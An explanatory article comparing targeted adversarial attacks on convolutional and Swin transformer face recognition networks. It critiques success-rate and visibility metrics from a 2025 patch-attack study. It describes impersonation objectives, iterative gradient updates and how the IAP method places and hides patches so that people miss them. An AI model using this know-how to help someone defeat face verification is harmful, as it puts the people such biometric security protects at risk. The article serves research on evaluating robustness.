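# Targeted adversarial attacks on face recognition: how results differ between convolutional and transformer networks

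## How face recognition networks work and how targeted attacks on them are measured

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. Border gates, payment services and social media sites use it, and nearly all current systems rely on a neural network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers. An adversarial attack on such a system alters the photograph, often so slightly that a person would not notice, to change the network's output. In a targeted attack, the altered photograph of one person must pass for a photograph of a specific other person chosen by the attacker.

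Through the 2010s, face recognition systems almost always used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Since 2020, designers have also been able to use transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. The two designs process a face differently enough that an attack might succeed more often on one of them, need a more visible alteration on one, or fail to carry over from one to the other. Whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on the threshold at which the system declares two faces the same, which is set outside the network.

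### From photograph to embedding

A face recognition system first finds the face in the image, aligns it to a standard position and crops it. The network's main part, called the backbone, then converts the crop into a fixed-length vector called the embedding. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce nearby embeddings, whatever the lighting or pose, and photographs of different people produce distant ones.

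Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a convolutional network for exactly this property. Its embedding has 128 numbers, which the network rescales so that the vector has length one; every face thus becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. The training examples come in threes: an anchor photograph a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Writing f for the network, the training loss is zero only when

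‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

so the stranger has to lie further from the anchor than the second photograph does, with 0.2 to spare. On a sphere of radius one the squared distance between two points runs from 0 to 4. To verify an identity, the system computes the squared distance between two embeddings and accepts the pair as one person if it falls below a decision threshold. In one set of photographs with varied pose and lighting that Schroff and colleagues used as an illustration, a threshold of 1.1 sorted every pair correctly.

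*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), now a common reference point in the attack literature, produces a similar embedding by training the network as a classifier. During training, the network's last layer has one weight vector for each person in the training set, some 85,000 people in one of the datasets. The loss falls as the angle between an image's embedding and its own person's vector shrinks. A penalty of 0.5 radian (about 29 degrees) is added to that angle, which forces each person's embeddings into a tight cluster. After training, Deng and colleagues discarded the last layer and kept the part of the network that outputs the embedding, here 512 numbers long.

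A face recognition network that kept its classification layer after training would be a closed-set classifier. It would output one score for each person on a list fixed at training time and return the name with the highest score, even for a photograph of a stranger. Verification is open-set, meaning that the people a system has to tell apart need not have appeared in its training data, and a face may match nobody.

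Attack studies use both set-ups, and their results are not interchangeable. To impersonate someone to a closed-set classifier, the altered photograph must raise the target's score above every other score on the list, so the outcome depends on who else is on it. In a verification system, the distance between the altered photograph and the target only has to fall below a threshold. A successful untargeted attack makes a classifier identify the wrong person but makes a verification system report no match.

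### Convolution, attention and windows

A convolutional layer multiplies a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, with each neighbourhood of the image and writes the results into a new grid of features. The same weights apply everywhere, so a face shifted to the left produces features shifted to the left. In the early layers, each feature depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Deeper layers combine these features, so each new feature can depend on a larger region of the image. ResNet, VGG and Inception are convolutional networks, as are MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which are smaller and designed for phones.

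Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, did away with the sliding filter. Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into squares of, typically, 16 by 16 pixels, which would divide a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 49 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector and adds a second, learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Then comes attention. From the contents of the patches the layer computes a set of weights for each patch, one weight for every patch in the image, and replaces the patch's vector with the weighted mixture:

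Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the patch vectors, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. A change to pixels in one corner of the image can affect the features of every patch from the first attention layer onwards. The mixing weights also depend on the image, so a perturbation can change them as well as the vectors they mix. It cannot change the weights of a convolutional filter, which are fixed after training.

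ViT has little built-in bias towards treating neighbouring pixels as related, so it has to learn most spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet (1.3 million labelled photographs), its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, it matched or outperformed them. This complicates comparisons of the two families under attack, because a good transformer has often been trained on far more data than the convolutional network it is compared with, and a difference in robustness could come from the data.

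The Swin transformer brings back some of convolution's locality. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used finer patches of 4 by 4 pixels and confined attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. In every second layer, the grid of windows moves three patches across and three down, so that patches previously separated by a window border can share a window and exchange information. Between stages, the network merges each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one. This reduces the grid in steps from a quarter of the image's height and width to one thirty-second, the same sequence of resolutions as in a ResNet or VGG. Windowed attention was chosen to save computation, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, while that of global attention grows with the square of that number. Swin is useful for studying attacks because it mixes information locally at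 first and widely later, as a convolutional network does, but mixes it by attention. Its smallest version, Swin-Tiny, needs about as much computation as a ResNet-50, and Swin-Base about as much as ViT-Base, so experimenters have natural pairs to compare.

### What the threshold does to a result

A threshold trades one kind of error against another. The false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that a system wrongly accepts:

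FAR(δ) = (different-person pairs with squared distance at most δ) / (all different-person pairs)

Lowering the threshold δ rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone needs a false accept, so with a lower δ the attacker must move the face's embedding closer to the target's.

Some publications state thresholds as squared distances and others as cosine similarities, the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings. For vectors of length one the two are equivalent:

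‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

Identical embeddings have distance 0 and cosine 1. Embeddings at right angles have distance 2 and cosine 0.

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of fifteen convolutional face networks, reports the threshold used for each. Each threshold is the optimal value on the standard test pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used collection of photographs from the web. Three of these thresholds show how much an attack's measured success can depend on the threshold. For example, two altered photographs might each reach the same similarity to the target person on all three networks: 0.25 for the first (squared distance 1.50) and 0.35 for the second (squared distance 1.30).

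| Network | Threshold (squared distance) | Equivalent cosine | Photograph at cosine 0.25 | Photograph at cosine 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1.159 | 0.42 | rejected | rejected |
| ArcFace | 1.432 | 0.28 | rejected | accepted |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.619 | 0.19 | accepted | accepted |

The first photograph fools only ShuffleNetV1, and the second also fools ArcFace. This example sets the embedding equally close to the target in all three networks, so the results differ only because the thresholds differ. A study that reported only success or failure would rank ShuffleNetV1 as the weakest of the three and FaceNet as the strongest.

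Face recognition networks spread their embeddings over the sphere differently, so a cosine similarity of 0.25 between strangers may be routine on one network and rare on another. A low threshold is therefore not a defect in itself, and it is fairer to compare networks with each threshold set to give the same false accept rate. LFW is poorly suited to this at strict settings because its standard protocol has only 3,000 different-person pairs. A single false accept is already a rate of 0.033 per cent, which is too coarse for tuning a system that should admit one impostor in 10,000 (0.01 per cent).

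*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained and compared ResNets and small ViTs for airport security, without testing any attacks. It set each network's threshold at the stricter false accept rate of 0.01 per cent, using 100,000 pairs of unmasked faces. The resulting similarity thresholds were between 0.296 and 0.326 for the ResNets, 0.290 for ViT-Tiny and 0.299 for ViT-Small. Two other training runs of ViT-Tiny, both less accurate, needed about 0.356. Thresholds thus varied more between training runs of this one transformer than between the two families. The study gives no evidence that transformers in general need higher or lower thresholds than convolutional networks.

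### The impersonation objective and how an attack solves it

The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) sorts attacks by goal and by the attacker's knowledge. A targeted attack on a face recognition system is called impersonation, and it tries to make the system match a face to a specific other person. An untargeted attack, called dodging, only tries to stop the face from matching its owner. Dodging is generally easier because many wrong outputs count as success, while impersonation requires a specific one. Results for one goal do not carry over to the other, so a network that resists impersonation well may still be easy to dodge.

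The second distinction concerns what the attacker can inspect. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the whole victim network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. Without that access, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, another network they can inspect, and submit the result to the victim. This works to the extent that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, transfer is easier between networks with the same architecture but different training data than between networks with different architectures.

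For verification, Yang and colleagues write impersonation as a minimisation. Let x be the attacker's photograph, r a photograph of the target person, and D(x′, r) = ‖f(x′) − f(r)‖² the squared distance between embeddings. The attack looks for the altered image x′ that solves

minimise D(x′, r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change to the pixels that the experimenter allows. For dodging, r is another photograph of the attacker and the attack maximises D instead.

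No formula gives the solution directly, since f is a network with millions of weights. But the same procedure that trains a network, working backwards from output to input, also yields the gradient of D with respect to the image: for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the distance, and how steeply. The basic iterative method uses this gradient again and again:

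xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇D(xₜ, r)) )

At each step, the attack moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that brings the image's embedding closer to the target's. The clip operation then pulls back any value that has moved beyond the budget ε. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new image because the direction that helps changes as the image changes. Yang and colleagues set α to 1.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel can reach the edge of its budget and move partway back. They ran 20 steps in the white-box tests and 100 when they wanted the result to transfer. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single full-size step. A momentum variant averages the current gradient with earlier ones, which steadies the direction and tends to help transfer.

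Another method, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised for classifiers, looks for the smallest sufficient change instead of the greatest effect within a budget. In its original form it relies on a classifier's scores for each class, and a face network that outputs only an embedding has none. Yang and colleagues rewrote it in terms of distance. For impersonation their version amounts to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(D(x′, r) − δ, 0)

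with c a weight that a search adjusts. As soon as the distance drops below the threshold δ the second term vanishes, and all that remains is to make the alteration smaller. The threshold has moved from the scoring of the attack into its computation, so two networks with different thresholds give the attack different problems from the outset.

Attacks on closed-set classifiers have no reference photograph r. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, a white-box method for adversarial patches, name a target class and minimise the cross-entropy for it, a quantity that shrinks as the network's probability for that class grows, while pushing up the cross-entropy for the true class. A further term penalises visible change. The alteration is also of another kind. A mask m marks a small rectangle of the image, and the attack replaces the pixels inside it with new content p:

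x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the rectangle stays as it was, and inside it no budget limits how far a pixel may move. Comparing a patch attack with a whole-image attack by their budgets is therefore meaningless; one constrains where the change may fall and the other how strong it may be.

In verification, a transfer attack reduces the distance between embeddings on the surrogate, but the victim's embedding and threshold determine whether it succeeds. A perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's threshold may fail on the victim if it loses some of its effect in transfer, which is a reason to keep reducing the distance long after the surrogate accepts the pair.

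### Success rates and minimum perturbations

The attack success rate is the share of attempted images, or pairs of images, on which the attack reaches its goal. It can be interpreted only alongside the goal, the budget and the threshold. With a budget of zero, the impersonation success rate on a set of different-person pairs equals the false accept rate on those pairs, because the network accepts a few of them as matches even without an attack. This rate is low on an accurate network, but not relative to the success rate of a weak attack, as transferred impersonation attacks can be.

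If the perturbation budget is large enough, a white-box attack may succeed on nearly every image for nearly every network, so the success rate no longer separates one network from another. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the minimum perturbation. For each pair, they search for the smallest ε at which the attack still succeeds, halving the interval ten times, and then take the median over all pairs. A higher median means a more resistant network. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows the results across the whole range of budgets, and the curve passes 50 per cent at the median minimum perturbation. Both measures depend on the attack used. A stronger method may find a smaller change that a weaker one missed, so a measured minimum is an upper bound on the true one.

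Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Since the ℓ2 norm grows with the number of pixels and face networks differ in input size, Yang and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of values, which gives roughly the typical change per value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, shifting every value by 8 gives 8 on both measures, but shifting one value in a hundred by 100 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 100 and a normalised ℓ2 norm of 10. This difference alone can make networks rank differently under the two norms.

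### How visible is the change?

Neither norm tracks the eye very well. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, made the point with a photograph of a boat, which they degraded in five ways while holding the mean squared error at 210 each time. Uniform brightening left the picture looking almost untouched. Blurring and heavy JPEG compression plainly spoiled it. Their alternative, the structural similarity index or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images in three respects: average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after both have been factored out. In its usual form, for windows x and y,

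SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Averaging over all windows gives the score for the image, with 1 for identical pictures. The brightened boat scored 0.99, the blurred one 0.71 and the compressed one 0.69.

SSIM is averaged over the whole image, so if a patch covers five per cent of the image and completely destroys the structure beneath it, the score is still roughly 0.95. A high SSIM for the full image is therefore weak evidence that nobody would notice the patch, and a score for the patch region alone is more informative.

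Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, replaces hand-built statistics with the internal features of a trained network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both images through a network, collect the features y and y′ at several layers, scale them to unit length at each position, and compute

LPIPS = sum over layers of the average, over positions, of ‖w ⊙ (y − y′)‖²

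The weights w are fitted to human judgments. A score of 0 means no difference, and lower scores mean less visible changes. To test such measures, the researchers showed people a small image with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. Over six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. Network features without fitted weights agreed with people in 67.0 to 68.9 per cent of cases, compared with 63.1 for SSIM and 63.2 for ℓ2 distance. The gain is real but modest, given that guessing would score 50. The distortions were blur, noise, compression, warping and the output of image-processing software. They did not include adversarial perturbations, and the test did not concentrate on faces, where people may notice flaws more quickly.

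Zhang and colleagues compute LPIPS from three convolutional networks, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG, which could bias a comparison of attacks on convolutional and transformer networks. An attack on a convolutional network works by disturbing convolutional features, and if some of that disturbance carries over to VGG or AlexNet, the LPIPS score will rise even where the eye sees nothing new. An attack on a transformer might disturb those features less and so get a better score for the same visible change. These judgments of ordinary distortions cannot show how large the effect is, or whether it matters in practice. Later work has questioned whether a measure needs deep features to match human judgment. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) proposes an index without them, and cites evidence that networks better at classification can be worse at measuring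 perceptual similarity. SSIM uses no network and so cannot favour either family in this way, which is a good reason to read the two scores together.

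## One targeted patch attack on two convolutional and two transformer networks

Attack studies usually test one family of network, and they differ so much in images, targets and budgets that their success rates are hardly comparable. To show that their patch method, IAP (Invisible Adversarial Patch), worked on more than one design, Dutta and Zhang ran the same targeted attacks on the same face photographs against two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and Swin-Base. This also made the results comparable across the two families. They repeated the tests with ordinary photographs from ImageNet. All the attacks in this comparison are white-box, and the networks are closed-set classifiers.

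### How IAP places and hides a patch

IAP first computes two maps of the photograph, one showing which regions matter to the network and the other showing where people would be slow to notice a change. It uses them to select a patch location with both properties.

The first map, J, comes from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a common way of estimating which parts of an image raised the score of a class. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of coarse feature maps. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the results and keeps only the positive values. IAP computes J for the person actually in the photograph, so high values mark the regions the network uses to recognise that person.

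The second map estimates how sensitive the eye is to a change at each pixel. IAP measures how much the pixel varies from its neighbours along the horizontal and along the vertical, takes the smaller of the two values, and calls its square root σ. The sensitivity is then

Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

where λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Smooth skin has high sensitivity, and hair or patterned cloth has low sensitivity. A clean horizontal or vertical edge varies strongly in one direction only, so taking the smaller value keeps the patch away from such edges, where people notice changes easily. IAP slides a window the size of the patch across the image, adds up J / Sens over the pixels inside it, and puts the patch where the total is highest.

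The attack then changes the pixels in that window step by step to reduce a loss with three terms:

loss = w₁ · CE(target) − w₂ · CE(true person) + w₃ · D

CE is the cross-entropy for the named class, and D is the visible distortion, calculated by multiplying each pixel's change by that pixel's sensitivity and averaging over the patch. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between fooling the network and limiting visible distortion.

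The rule for changing the pixels does most of the hiding. With p for the content of the patch, η for the step size and ḡ for the gradient of the loss averaged over the red, green and blue channels, each step is

p ← p − η · ḡ · p / Sens

The patch starts as the original pixels. Because the step is proportional to p and ḡ is the same for all three channels, the red, green and blue values of a pixel rise or fall by the same percentage. A skin-coloured pixel with values of 200, 150 and 120 might become 180, 135 and 108, which is darker but the same hue. Dividing by the sensitivity makes the steps larger in busy areas and smaller in smooth ones.

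Dutta and Zhang tested the contribution of each part of their attack on ImageNet, with Swin-Base as the victim. When they replaced their update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each colour channel separately, success rose from 99.4 to 100 per cent, but LPIPS inside the patch rose from 0.07 to 0.66 and SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Removing the distortion term had almost no effect, with LPIPS at 0.111 without it and 0.108 at the best setting. The visibility of an IAP patch thus depends mainly on how well the update rule, which brightens and darkens pixels without changing their hue, works against the victim network.

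### The face experiment

The faces come from VGGFace, a collection of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) had chosen ten of these people and divided their photographs into 3,178 for training, 922 for validation and 470 for testing. Dutta and Zhang retrained each of the four networks on the training photographs as a ten-way classifier and attacked the test photographs that the network classified correctly. They ran every attack three times, once each with A. J. Buckley, Aamir Khan and Aaron Staton as the target identity.

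The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the patch measured 84 by 84, or 14 per cent of the image area. IAP stopped when the network's confidence in the target reached 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. If it failed, it restarted with a new step size, up to three times. Against Swin-Base, the attack needed 379 steps on average and took about 19 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor.

An attack counted as successful if the target had the highest of the ten scores, even if its confidence never reached the stopping level of 0.9. Successful attacks on faces had an average confidence of 0.86, so some of them must have ended below 0.9.

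The 470 test photographs include pictures of the targets themselves, which would count as successes without any attack. The published percentages suggest that the researchers left these out. For example, IAP's rate of 99.53 per cent on VGG16 with Aaron Staton as the target fits two failures in about 425 photographs, but does not fit any whole number of failures in 470. Removing one identity in ten would leave about 423 photographs.

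### Success and visibility on faces and on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Dutta and Zhang used the networks' pre-trained weights and 1,000 correctly classified photographs, one from each class, with "toaster" as the target. The table gives IAP's results on both sets of images, with LPIPS and SSIM measured only inside the patch.

| Victim | Faces: success (%) | Faces: LPIPS | Faces: SSIM | ImageNet: success (%) | ImageNet: LPIPS | ImageNet: SSIM |
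|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 99.5 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 99.4 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 99.1 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Swin-Tiny | 99.1 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Swin-Base | 98.2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 99.4 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The success rates do not separate the two families. On faces, VGG16 and the two Swin networks lie within about a point of one another. For a rate p measured on n images, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

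1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

which for 470 images comes to about 1 point either way at these rates, so the order of the three could easily be chance. ResNet-50, at 94.5 per cent with a margin of about 2 points, does seem harder to attack. But its lower average comes from two of the three targets. With A. J. Buckley as the target, IAP succeeded on 98.8 per cent of images on ResNet-50, about as often as on the Swin networks. With Aamir Khan and Aaron Staton, it succeeded on 93.0 and 91.8 per cent, while every other network stayed at 97 per cent or above.

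Most of these rates are too close to 100 per cent to show much about resistance. A smaller patch would have left more room for differences. On ImageNet with Swin-Base, IAP's success rate fell from 99.4 per cent with a patch covering 14 per cent of the image to 90.7 per cent with one covering 4 per cent and 72.2 per cent with one covering 2 per cent. The published series covers only Swin-Base, so it does not show whether a convolutional network would have resisted better or worse.

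When success rates are nearly equal, the visibility of the patch is the more informative measure, because IAP stops once it succeeds. A network that needs a larger change should therefore end up with a more visible patch. On faces, the two transformers appear more resistant, since their patches have higher LPIPS and lower SSIM. Dutta and Zhang also report three other scores of visible change for every victim and target. On all five scores, the least visible of the six Swin results (two networks, three targets) is more visible than any of the six convolutional results.

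The order reverses on ImageNet, where the Swin patches are the least visible, with LPIPS of 0.06 and 0.07 against 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.23 for VGG16. The order also reverses under SSIM, so a bias of LPIPS in favour of attacks on transformers cannot explain the change.

Part of the change may come from the photographs. Faces have large areas of smooth skin, which give IAP fewer places to hide a patch. This would make patches more visible on any network, but VGG16's LPIPS was slightly lower on faces than on ImageNet, while the Swin networks' was about four times as high. The two experiments also differ in the number of classes, the target and the training of the networks. Retraining on 3,178 face photographs could have affected the four networks differently, but no experiment in the study isolates its effect. The advantage moved from one type of network to the other when the task changed,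 so it is hard to attribute to architecture alone.

### Other attacks rank the victims differently

Dutta and Zhang ran four older patch attacks on the same networks, with the same patch size and targets. One, which they call Google Patch, comes from *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). It optimises a single pattern over many images, and the printed pattern makes a classifier report the target class in almost any scene. LaVAN, by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), also uses visible noise of unlimited strength, but fits it to a small area away from the main object. Both attacks produce patches that anyone would notice, with SSIM close to zero.

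GDPA, Li and Ji's method, trains a second network, the generator, to produce a pattern and a location for each photograph in a single pass. A setting called α controls how the pattern blends with the image underneath. At a value of 1, the pattern completely replaces that part of the image. Dutta and Zhang set α to 0.4 for the comparison. MPGD (masked projected gradient descent) confines the ordinary iterative attack to the patch and changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

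The table gives the success rates on faces in per cent, averaged over the three targets.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin-Tiny | Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 97.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 97.9 |
| LaVAN | 99.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| GDPA | 99.1 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 72.4 |
| MPGD | 67.1 | 86.9 | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| IAP | 94.5 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.2 |

Google Patch and LaVAN succeed almost everywhere, so their results can't be used to rank the networks. The results of the other two older attacks conflict. MPGD does worst on ResNet-50 and best on Swin-Tiny, which, taken alone, would suggest that transformers are easier to attack. GDPA does best on ResNet-50 and worst on Swin-Base. Both gaps exceed 20 points, far more than the sampling error of about 4 points either way for rates around 70 per cent.

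GDPA's failures on Swin-Base are weak evidence that the network resists patch attacks, since IAP succeeded on it 98.2 per cent of the time with a less visible patch. GDPA's generator learns from the training photographs and then produces each patch without further optimisation, so a low success rate may only mean that the generator learned poorly against this network. The choice of α probably also lowered GDPA's success rate. In Li and Ji's tests on a convolutional face classifier, patches covering 5 or 10 per cent of the image came close to their best success rate only when α was at least 0.6.

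MPGD deserves more attention because its fixed budget makes it complementary to IAP. Its patches are about equally visible on all four face networks, with LPIPS between 0.37 and 0.42, so its success rates compare the networks at roughly equal visibility, while IAP compares patch visibility at roughly equal success. If both measured the same resistance, MPGD would fail more often on the networks where IAP needs a more visible patch.

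IAP and MPGD gave opposite results. On faces, IAP needed more visible patches for the Swin networks, yet MPGD succeeded on them more often than on either convolutional network. On ImageNet, IAP's patches for Swin-Base were among the least visible, yet MPGD succeeded on only 70.5 per cent of images there, compared with 96.5 to 98.8 per cent on the other three networks. This may be because the attacks change images differently. MPGD can shift the hue of every pixel, but only slightly, while IAP can change brightness a great deal but must leave the hue alone. A network could be vulnerable to one kind of change and fairly resistant to the other. The study does not test this explanation, but its results show that a network that needs a larger perturbation under one of these attacks is not necessarily more resistant to the other.

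MPGD also has its lowest success rate on different networks in the two experiments, Swin-Base on ImageNet and ResNet-50 on faces. GDPA is more consistent, with lower success on the Swin networks in both experiments. On ImageNet, it succeeds 83.7 and 85.1 per cent of the time on the Swin networks, compared with 93.7 per cent on ResNet-50 and 89.2 per cent on VGG16.

### The choice of target identity

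The averages hide large differences in success rate between the three people the attacks tried to impersonate. The table shows the rates, in per cent, for the combinations most relevant to the comparison.

| Attack and victim | A. J. Buckley | Aamir Khan | Aaron Staton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPGD on ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 52.5 |
| MPGD on Swin-Base | 97.9 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| GDPA on Swin-Tiny | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
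| GDPA on Swin-Base | 77.2 | 55.1 | 84.9 |
| IAP on ResNet-50 | 98.8 | 93.0 | 91.8 |

On ResNet-50, MPGD's success rate varies by more than 25 points depending on the target, which is more than the difference between the average rates for ResNet-50 and VGG16. The hardest person to impersonate also varies. For MPGD, it is Aaron Staton on ResNet-50 and Aamir Khan on Swin-Base. For GDPA, Aamir Khan is the easiest target on Swin-Tiny but the hardest on Swin-Base, although the two networks share a design and differ mainly in size.

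Success also depends on the target in ordinary image classification. Karmon and colleagues could make the convolutional network Inception v3 misclassify pictures of bananas as a baseball 98 per cent of the time, but as a volcano only 6 per cent. They suspected that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local texture more easily than one that depends on overall shape. That explanation doesn't apply well to three human faces. Alternatively, the decision boundaries around the ten people may have happened to differ between the retrained networks, in which case another round of training could change which target is hardest.

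With only three targets, an average can depend heavily on who they are. MPGD's success rate on ResNet-50 was 78.1 per cent with A. J. Buckley as the target, but 52.5 per cent with Aaron Staton. The ± figures that Dutta and Zhang give with each face average measure this spread across targets, not how much the result would vary if someone retrained the same network.

One of the published success rates for individual targets is almost certainly wrong. The supplement gives 80.3 per cent for Google Patch on ResNet-50 with Aaron Staton as the target. With the other two targets at 98.0 and 99.5, the average would be 92.6, but the main results give 97.7. A rate of 95.7 would reproduce both the published average and the published spread. The visibility scores beside the 80.3 figure are also identical to those for A. J. Buckley, which suggests a copying mistake. The figure is still in the supplement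 of the version that Dutta and Zhang published at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. All the other success rates by target match the averages to within rounding, so the error does not affect the comparison of MPGD, GDPA and IAP.

### Whether people notice the patch

LPIPS and SSIM only estimate what people see, so Dutta and Zhang also asked 28 people to spot the altered images. All had a background in machine learning, and most were familiar with adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of one clean and one altered image, with MPGD used for half the pairs and IAP for the other half. For each pair, they could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked altered. They identified the altered image in 94.5 per cent of the MPGD pairs and 4.2 per cent of the IAP pairs.

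This is strong evidence that IAP hides its changes much better than MPGD does. It does not help compare the architectures, because the researchers do not separate the results by victim network. They also do not state which network the pairs came from, or whether the pairs showed faces or ImageNet scenes.

The format also makes small differences hard to detect. Random guesses among the four answers would be right a quarter of the time, so a rate of 4.2 per cent means that participants mostly did not guess, and could answer that both images looked clean. If they had been forced to choose between left and right, even a faint suspicion would have raised the rate above 50 per cent. It therefore remains open whether people can see the difference between a face patch with an SSIM of 0.92, the average for VGG16, and one with 0.86, the average for the Swin networks.

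### Grad-CAM and the Swin networks

Brown and colleagues had described their patch as extremely salient, meaning that the network responds to it instead of the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues disagreed. They used gradients to trace wrong classifications back to the pixels and found that much of the response lay outside the patch, and in some images almost all of it did. The disagreement matters because many defences find a patch by looking for an unusually salient region.

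Dutta and Zhang computed the Grad-CAM map of each altered image and checked whether its highest point lay inside the patch. It lay outside in 53.7 per cent of images on ResNet-50, 72.2 on VGG16, 73.1 on Swin-Tiny and 81.3 on Swin-Base. They took this as a sign that the patches are stealthy, but the patch covers only 14 per cent of the image, so a random point would lie outside it 86 per cent of the time. The highest point therefore fell inside the patch more often than chance on all four networks, and more than three times as often on ResNet-50. IAP puts its patch where the original map was high, which could produce this overlap even if the patch attracted no extra response. Figures for the unaltered images would settle whether it did, but the study gives none.

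By this measure, ResNet-50 and Swin-Base are at opposite ends, but VGG16 and Swin-Tiny differ by only a point, so the figures do not separate the convolutional networks from the transformers. It is also unclear how far the figures can be compared. Dutta and Zhang define Grad-CAM on a network's last convolutional layer. The attention blocks of a Swin transformer contain no such layer, and Dutta and Zhang do not say which layer they used instead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which also applies Grad-CAM to Swin-Tiny, uses the output of the final transformer stage, a natural choice but not the only one.

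The omission is common. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers and found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. They counted well over 100 plausible ways to compute the map for a single standard ViT. On an example image, some of the resulting maps highlighted the object, while others looked almost like negatives of those maps.

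Grad-CAM is less of a problem on Swin than on ViT because Swin's last stage still outputs a grid of features laid out like the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM on several networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. On average, 58 per cent of the map's total strength fell on the object with ResNet-50 and 51 per cent with Swin-Base, against 18 per cent for a random map. Small changes to the image disturbed the map about as little on Swin-Base as on ResNet-50, and far more on a plain ViT. Grad-CAM can therefore work on Swin when applied sensibly, at least for objects in ordinary photographs.

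For IAP, this affects the placement of the patch as well as the measurement of overlap, because both depend on the same map. A poor map would put the patch where the attack needs larger changes, making the victim look more resistant than it is. That could have contributed to the more visible Swin patches on faces, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same procedure produced the least visible patches on the same two designs with ImageNet.

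### Four networks and their training

For a claim about architecture, the sample is four networks, however many photographs the attacks used. If the networks ranked at random, both Swin networks would still rank above both convolutional ones, or below both, one time in three. The difference in visibility on faces is consistent across five scores and three targets, but these all describe the same four trained networks, so the difference is less persuasive than it looks.

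Success rates also differ as much within each family as between the two families. MPGD's average success on faces is 77.0 per cent for the convolutional pair and 93.4 for the Swin pair, a gap of 16 points, but ResNet-50 and VGG16 differ from each other by 20. For GDPA, the family averages differ by 14 points and the two Swin networks by 23. Swin-Tiny and ResNet-50 are the fairest pair to compare because they need about the same amount of computation. MPGD's success rate is 28 points higher on Swin-Tiny than on ResNet-50, IAP's is 5 points higher, and GDPA's is 4 points lower.

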